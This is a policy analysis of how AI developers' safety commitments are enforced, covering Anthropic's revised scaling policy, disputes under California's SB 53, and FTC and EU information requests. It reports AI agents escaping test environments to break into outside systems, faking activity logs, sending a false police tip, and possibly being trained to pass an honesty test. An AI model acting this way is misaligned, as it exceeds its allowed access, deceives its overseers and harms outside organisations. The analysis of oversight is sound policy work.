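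Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic sales, so it is some evidence that the company will limit a release without a binding promise. But restricting who can use one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and Anthropic had a successor ready for the public within months. The Commerce Department's order had nothing to do with a broken promise, but it shows that a government with legal authority can stop an AI model far faster than the nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom.

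In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if several leading companies, including some in both the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate.

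### Honest revision or no commitment at all?

Karnofsky argues that people should judge a change to a safety policy on its merits, without presuming that loosening is dishonourable. Companies wrote these policies for technology that did not yet exist, and some of their early guesses were bound to be wrong. If critics punish every admission of a mistake, companies will keep bad rules and evade them. He also thought that waiting to change the policy until the pause was about to apply would have sent a worse signal.

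Openness does have value. Anthropic published the new text and explained its reasons, which let others object. A company that secretly ignored its thresholds would have left governments and employees relying on a protection that no longer existed.

Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, but it still didn't keep it. In 2023 the company said it expected mostly incremental changes and described a substantial loosening as an emergency measure. The 2026 change was a substantial loosening, but Karnofsky says high risk from current AI systems did not prompt it, so it was not a response to the kind of emergency Anthropic had described. The company could correctly reply that it had predicted incremental changes rather than promised them, and that its board could always rewrite the policy. For those same reasons, outsiders should not have relied on the pause as much as Anthropic's description encouraged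 them to.

The policy did constrain Anthropic, and the critics go too far if they mean that it never did. It led the company to build safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected. It also worked as a public target that was embarrassing to miss, which is roughly what Karnofsky says he wanted. But it failed as a guarantee that Anthropic would stop, before any model had tested it.

### What notice or outside consent would change

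A company could make its promises harder to rewrite by committing to give notice before loosening them. Suppose Brackwater needs four months to finish the safeguards for a new model. If its policy requires six months' notice of any loosening, Brackwater would gain nothing by weakening the rule, because the safeguards would be ready before the change took effect. It could still tighten the policy immediately in response to new dangers.

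A notice period deters a company from weakening a promise only if it lasts longer than the delay the company wants to avoid. If the safeguards would take three years, Brackwater could give six months' notice and still save two and a half years. Anthropic's higher security standards may have been a similar case. Six months' notice would still have given employees, customers and legislators time to respond before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic instead allowed itself to publish changes on the day they take effect.

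For longer delays, a company would need someone else's consent to loosen its policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate, since the company already has to consult it. Under version 3.0 of the policy, though, the board can approve a change even if the trust objects. Other companies could require the consent of an outside evaluator or a group of insurers.

Requiring consent would also answer part of Karnofsky's complaint about rigid commitments, because the company could still change a bad rule by persuading the other party that it was bad. Even with a consent requirement, the trust might have found his arguments convincing and approved version 3.0. The requirement would have to be in a contract that the other party could enforce, because if it existed only in Anthropic's own policy, the board could repeal it too.

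## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53: a dispute over a company's own rules

A law, like a contract, can stop a company from ignoring its own safety policy. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has let large AI developers write their own safety rules but made it illegal for them to break those rules. The first public dispute came within six weeks, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's policy required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy. Ten months after the release, there is still no public ruling.

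### What the law requires

The strictest duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must:

- publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and manage their own internal use of models, and then comply with it;
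- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
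- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with the framework.

The ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption doesn't cover the duty to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework might not be liable for misleading the public but still be liable for breaking its rules.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and companies can loosen their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is much weaker than requiring advance notice, because a company could relax a rule on the day it releases a model and explain why a month later.

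Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A watchdog group can complain, but it can't sue under this provision. The maximum is also tiny for the largest developers. For OpenAI, reportedly valued at $730 billion, $1 million is proportionally the same as about 14 cents for a person with $100,000.

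SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. A state emergency official told legislators that the July 2026 hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Most reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

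One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so there was an argument for including the hack. However, the category excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. It is unclear whether a test of hacking counts as one designed to provoke deception.

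### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangerous abilities. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can by itself carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. A table in the framework lists each threshold's risks in one column and the safeguards in the next.

The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against theft and misuse, as well as a line that begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". That line applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use of the model within OpenAI. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that works against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

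The line contains no exception, but the risk column beside it has a qualification. According to that column, a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", leave the company unable to manage all its other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

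OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that label. The Midas Project argued that this was enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

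The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for about five months, but with a delay, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. If the clause applied, the company had probably not met it.

### Which reading fits the text better?

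OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which calls the safeguards "risk-specific". This suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. Safeguards against misuse deal with criminals who want to use the model, while those against misalignment deal with a model that escapes its controls. The cybersecurity row mentions the second danger only in combination with long-range autonomy.

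But a separate table in the framework already covers long-range autonomy. There, OpenAI plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any category. If the line in the cybersecurity row applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. Courts are usually reluctant to read a clause in a way that makes it redundant. The row for biological and chemical weapons has no misalignment line, so OpenAI may have thought that hacking skill created a special problem. That would make sense, because a model could use the same skill to break out of its own restrictions.

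Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The critics seem to have the better reading, though a judge could plausibly side with OpenAI.

OpenAI's case is weaker on whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the new model before release, found it still producing new results after tens of hours of work. This makes the company's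 conclusion less certain, although working for a long time is not the same as running a cyberattack unaided.

OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but applied the label because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence that the model had the ability as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had required itself to rule out the ability in both cases, the safeguards would probably have been necessary even on its own reading of its rules.

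OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the release. SB 53 would have allowed it to add the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" and publish a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### What the attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There has been no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The office may have looked at the complaint and found it weak, or it may still be investigating.

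This silence matters because OpenAI kept releasing models under rules whose meaning was in dispute. After the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. A ruling in the spring would have settled the clause's meaning before the hack, but it might not have prevented it. The hack involved experimental models in a test, which may not have been a "large-scale internal deployment."

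A law like this gives a company little reason to delay releasing a model if it expects the attorney general not to sue. Suppose Brackwater, the invented AI company, thinks it has a 10% chance of being sued over a disputed clause and a 50% chance of losing if sued. With a maximum fine of $1 million, its expected fine is at most $50,000, probably far less than it would lose by delaying the release for a week. Legal costs and bad publicity would add to that, but only if it were sued.

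In September the Midas Project made a second complaint. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

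OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because readers can check without legal expertise whether a report contains a risk tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework when it releases a model, so unpublished tiers could be a violation too. If a court counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

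### A lying test and an unannounced model

A company can dispute whether a safety limit applies even when the limit is a precise number. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

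The article comes from the Midas Project, a party to several of these disputes. The group replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when the model acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. That seems right, and xAI could easily have written an exception for coding models. But SB 53 was not yet in force, so the attorney general could not have used it against xAI.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether the company made the model more honest in general or trained it to pass this test. A clear threshold makes breaches easier to recognise, but it also shows a company exactly how little it has to do.

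The dispute with Google was about when an update is big enough to need new tests. Google promises in its framework to run an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

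The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

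The scores alone don't show whether Google broke its promise. They compare a special reasoning mode with the ordinary model, so part of the gap may have existed before the update. Google may also have done every test it promised but not published the results in time. But if Deep Think ran on a new model, the public had access to it for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one.

SB 53 was in force by then, and it requires a report when a company releases a new or "substantially modified" model. But each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so Brackwater can write a definition that treats most of its releases as minor updates.

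### How a binding law can weaken promises

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. According to the Midas Project, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to any particular safeguards when a model reaches them. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore remove its promise to pause from version 3.0 of the voluntary policy without having to change the compliance framework.

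A company has a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because it has to word a policy more cautiously if a prosecutor may enforce every sentence. Suppose Brackwater makes 20 detailed promises and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. Its chance of breaking at least one is 64%. With only two such promises, the chance falls to about 10%. If Brackwater had to put everything in one binding document, it might delete the other 18 promises, and the public would lose a useful account of the company's intentions.

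Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, so it wasn't simply trying to escape regulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that other companies feel the same pressure to write a separate document for regulators, even though the maximum fine is small. They may worry more about an official finding against them, or about having to hand over internal records in a lawsuit, than about the fine.

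SB 53 still limits what a company can say about its voluntary policy, because the law bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern its official framework. If Anthropic claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it knew it hadn't, the attorney general could presumably sue. But the company can change that policy, or openly decide not to follow it, without breaking this rule.

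Stronger enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. One solution would be for an outside body to set minimum standards. The Midas Project points to accounting, where an independent board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules for American companies' accounts. An auditor can then check a company against standards it didn't choose.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. This uncertainty is a good reason not to write today's tests into a statute, but a legislature could still require every framework to include some specific safeguards for dangerous models and let the companies work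 out the details.

### Suing over what a company said

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. These laws are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on what a company chose to put in its safety framework.

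Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state can prove this, OpenAI's voluntary safety statements will be evidence against it.

Suing over deception works better for claims about what a company is doing now than for promises about what it will do. If a company says "we constantly monitor our tests," a court can ask whether that was true. A promise to pause if a future model becomes dangerous is harder to call deceptive, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. Such suits may also encourage companies to say less about safety, much as SB 53 seems to encourage vaguer frameworks.

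For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, whether or not the company made any promise. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta is asking for money and a court order to stop the risky practices. An order that restricts testing could matter far more than SB 53's fines to a company racing to build the next model.

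OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That response barely addresses the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, though it may be a fair complaint about which company Bonta chose to sue. The case is in its early stages, and no court has ruled on the claims.

Other suits are also testing whether courts will hold AI companies responsible for unsafe products. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Private claimants have sued over delusions and suicides that they attribute to the chatbot. Unlike people exposed to a small risk by a skipped safety test, these claimants allege serious personal losses, so they have a reason to go to court. But such cases can't begin until someone has been harmed.

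Bonta may have another source of leverage. KQED reports a link between OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company and an agreement with his office. A company that wants a prosecutor's approval has a reason to accept safety terms, and a prosecutor can usually enforce a signed agreement more easily than a promise in a blog post.

### Other states and Congress

New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which, like California's SB 53, requires leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Illinois has passed its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). With several states involved, at least one attorney general is more likely to act on a breach. But companies can still make vague promises, since one cautiously worded framework can satisfy all three laws.

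In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It has also backed state bills that would create a system of independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Independent assessors could have given a second opinion on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but they would not necessarily have had the authority to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

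Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 it rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt, made through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In March 2026 the White House again recommended overriding state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for companies to publish safety frameworks or let outsiders verify them.

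In mid-November 2026, a comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed. If Congress adopted the White House's approach, companies' safety frameworks could become purely voluntary again. California could still try to use its general laws on deception and public nuisance, unless Congress worded its override of state law broadly enough to block those too.

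## Government requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Ruling on an AI company's safety record requires evidence, and the company usually holds most of it. In 2026, several governments tried to get that evidence after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside systems.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their test environments and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations.

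The table lists the main kinds of request by legal force, starting with a private group's questions from before the incidents.

| Who asked | Power | Penalty for refusing or misleading | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center, a policy institute | None | None | Statements, some on the same day and some 12 days late |
| UK and US government testers | Agreement with the company | None for refusing | Access to models, not always before release |
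| European Commission, informally | Talks under the AI Act | No clear fine, but a formal request may follow | Documents that the Commission found insufficient |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Civil subpoena | Court order, then contempt; lying is a crime | Not public |
| European Commission, formally | Request under the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Replies by early December |

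### Questions with no legal force

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University emailed companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate accord on AI in elections. It asked each company to state in writing, by 16 January 2025, what it had done to meet each promise, and said it would use the replies to judge the companies' progress in a report.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied the same day and pointed to an update it had already published. Google replied a day late with a long list arranged by promise. A week after the deadline, Amazon wrote that staff absences had delayed its reply, and it sent its statement on 28 January.

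That statement, in an email from Schrantz (2025), covers red-teaming, watermarks and customer data encryption, but does not mention the promise to protect model weights from disloyal staff. Under the same promise, Google listed a security framework and an industry coalition, but no programme for catching insiders. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence that Amazon ran such a programme for its Nova models, and a direct question produced none.

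Companies will therefore answer without being threatened, at least when they can reuse material they are willing to publish. But that winter, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic directly answered a similar question from FedScoop.

### Testing by agreement

Governments can learn some things by testing the models themselves rather than asking the companies. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The American agreements date from August 2024 and give the center access to major new models before and after release.

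A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to trust the company's description of a model. The American centre's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex gave critics some evidence against OpenAI's view of the model's autonomy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own test runs.

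A voluntary agreement gives the tester little power over a company that delays. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after its public release. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That same month, Anthropic publicly released a successor to Mythos. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

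Testing a finished model also reveals little about past incidents. It can't show what an earlier version did on the company's own network in May, or when the engineers noticed. An investigator needs the company's logs and emails to find that out.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit.

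Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. These details come from an unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), which Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises. The request for marketing materials makes sense because the agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law, and a deception case depends on what a company told its customers.

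On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The demand came on the day Anthropic was pitching its planned share offering to investors. The company has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A company about to sell shares has an extra reason to avoid a public fight with a regulator, though nothing suggests the FTC chose the date for that reason.

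The FTC can't fine a company just for ignoring one of these demands, so it has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. This is slower than an automatic fine, but the agency has a clear legal right to go to court, which congressional committees have struggled to establish against the executive branch. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Testimony can also fill gaps in the documents. If Brackwater, the invented AI company, left its most damaging emails out of a reply, a lawyer could still ask an engineer under oath whether anyone had seen the problem coming. To hide what the emails showed, the engineer would have to lie or refuse to answer.

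FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell what either company has supplied or how quickly. Recipients usually negotiate the scope and timetable of a demand, and a 50-page demand contains a lot to negotiate. The agency has published no finding against either company.

A private lawsuit is another way to obtain records. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. If the case goes ahead, the nonprofit could demand internal documents. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

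### The European Commission's informal and formal questions

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the companies that make general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission's AI Office held informal talks with the companies. The Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

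Even before August, the companies knew they could face mandatory requests. Pisonero Hernández reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had pointed out that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn the company about possible fines. The company must supply the information. It can answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they mislead the Commission.

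The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The fine applies to a company that intentionally or negligently ignores a formal request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If Brackwater had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

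The same maximum fine applies to breaking the AI Act's safety rules, so Brackwater could not lower its maximum by refusing to hand over proof of a breach. Answering selectively would be more tempting, because if the company had only a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €60 million.

The AI Office has ways to raise that chance. It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, and require the company to turn off any logs that would show what the Office's inspectors were doing.

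It is less clear whether a company risks a fine for misleading the Commission in informal talks. Article 101 penalises a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", without mentioning a formal request. But Article 91 requires the Commission to warn of this fine in its formal requests. This suggests that the fine applies only to answers to those requests, though a cautious company would not rely on that reading.

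### From voluntary documents to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission confirmed that it had also been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether they were among the recipients, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

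According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen later said that some developers, whom she did not name, had not received a request about safety and security because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation of models and how companies monitor how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

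Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Both companies had replied by 4 December, so neither took more than about nine weeks. That is quick compared with Congress's disputes with presidents. But by then, over four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the company had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

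By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open one that month or in January. The companies' replies are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether they were more complete than the documents the companies had volunteered.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand information and test models before it opens formal proceedings. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market at that stage if it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. Formal proceedings matter mainly because they can end in a fine. Before deciding, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

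A large maximum fine is not enough to make the threat credible. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). President Trump also threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reports. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a powerful American company, but the tariff threat might make it hesitate next time.

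### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He believes that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny quotes these remarks and a reply from an unnamed Commission official, who said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission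 compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a law, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is one. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and an accident doesn't seem to fit the usual meaning of "release". The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory than an agent's attack on Hugging Face, even though such an attack takes place in the real world.

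The Commission may have a better argument if it focuses on the company's precautions. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this because it requires companies with the most advanced models to assess serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. A company could reply that this duty begins only when it puts the model on the market.

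Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if the company never sells it. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model for ordinary work when its agents escaped, the company would have a weaker claim to the exemption. If the model had been used only in training runs and tests, Apollo's argument would not help the Commission much.

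No court has ruled on this, but a company has good reason to answer questions even if it thinks the exemption protects it. Suppose Brackwater is 70% sure that the Act doesn't cover its tests. Refusing a formal request would then have an expected cost of up to €180 million, because there is a 30% chance that Brackwater is wrong and could be fined up to €600 million. The actual fine might be far smaller, since the Act requires it to be proportionate, but answering would probably still be cheaper. A regulator can therefore get answers even when its power to demand them is disputed, much as a claimant with a 30% chance of winning can get a settlement.

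### Incidents that nobody knew to ask about

A regulator can demand records only if it suspects that something happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

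In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so the police had it on file for about two months without knowing that an AI had sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A subpoena would not have shortened either delay, because nobody in Canberra or Philadelphia knew there was anything to request. The two companies may also have been slow to notice. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

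Slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies. A law could require a company whose agents enter someone else's system to tell the owner within, say, three days of finding out. That would help if the company knew about an incident and kept quiet. But the deadline would never start for a company that didn't check its logs, so the law would also have to require regular searches. Existing rules would probably not have covered these cases, at least in California, where officials decided that even the Hugging Face hack was not serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty.

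The companies deserve some credit for disclosing embarrassing incidents at all. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, that Anthropic had admitted its models had hacked three organisations. Anthropic may have wanted to speak before anyone could compel it to, but OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search, which explains the date just as well.

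### Do companies answer because a formal demand could follow?

The Commission's informal questions look like another case of bargaining in the shadow of the law. Suppose a formal request would cost Brackwater 100 in legal work and exposure to fines, and that a thin answer to an informal question raises the chance of a formal request from 10% to 50%. Brackwater should then be willing to spend up to 40 on a fuller answer.

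Some evidence fits this. After months of holding back, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos about two months before the Commission could have demanded access. Virkkunen's explanation for leaving some developers out of the August requests also suggests that companies could avoid a formal request by cooperating informally.

However, Anthropic may have agreed for other reasons. Pisonero Hernández reports that it had also offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. By June it had a successor ready for release, so the older model may have become less sensitive. The Brennan Center also got answers, although it could not follow up with a formal demand. A reply alone is therefore weak evidence that a company fears anything. It is more informative if it contains something the company would have preferred to keep private.

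The AI Office's experience in October suggests that the possibility of a formal request has no strong effect on what companies disclose voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the office could make formal requests, but the documents they volunteered were still not good enough. They may have doubted that the office would use its new powers against them so soon. If so, their next informal answers should be fuller, now that it has.

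Comparing the EU with a country that gained no new powers would be a better test of the powers' effect than only comparing answers from before and after 2 August, because the hacks became public in July and might have made companies more forthcoming anyway. Suppose Brackwater used to take 60 days to answer both the EU and the UK, and now takes 30 days for the EU and 45 for the UK. Publicity could explain the UK's 15-day improvement and the same amount of the EU's 30-day improvement, and the new powers could explain the other 15 days. This could still understate the powers' effect if Brackwater answers the UK faster because it has already prepared the same file for the EU.

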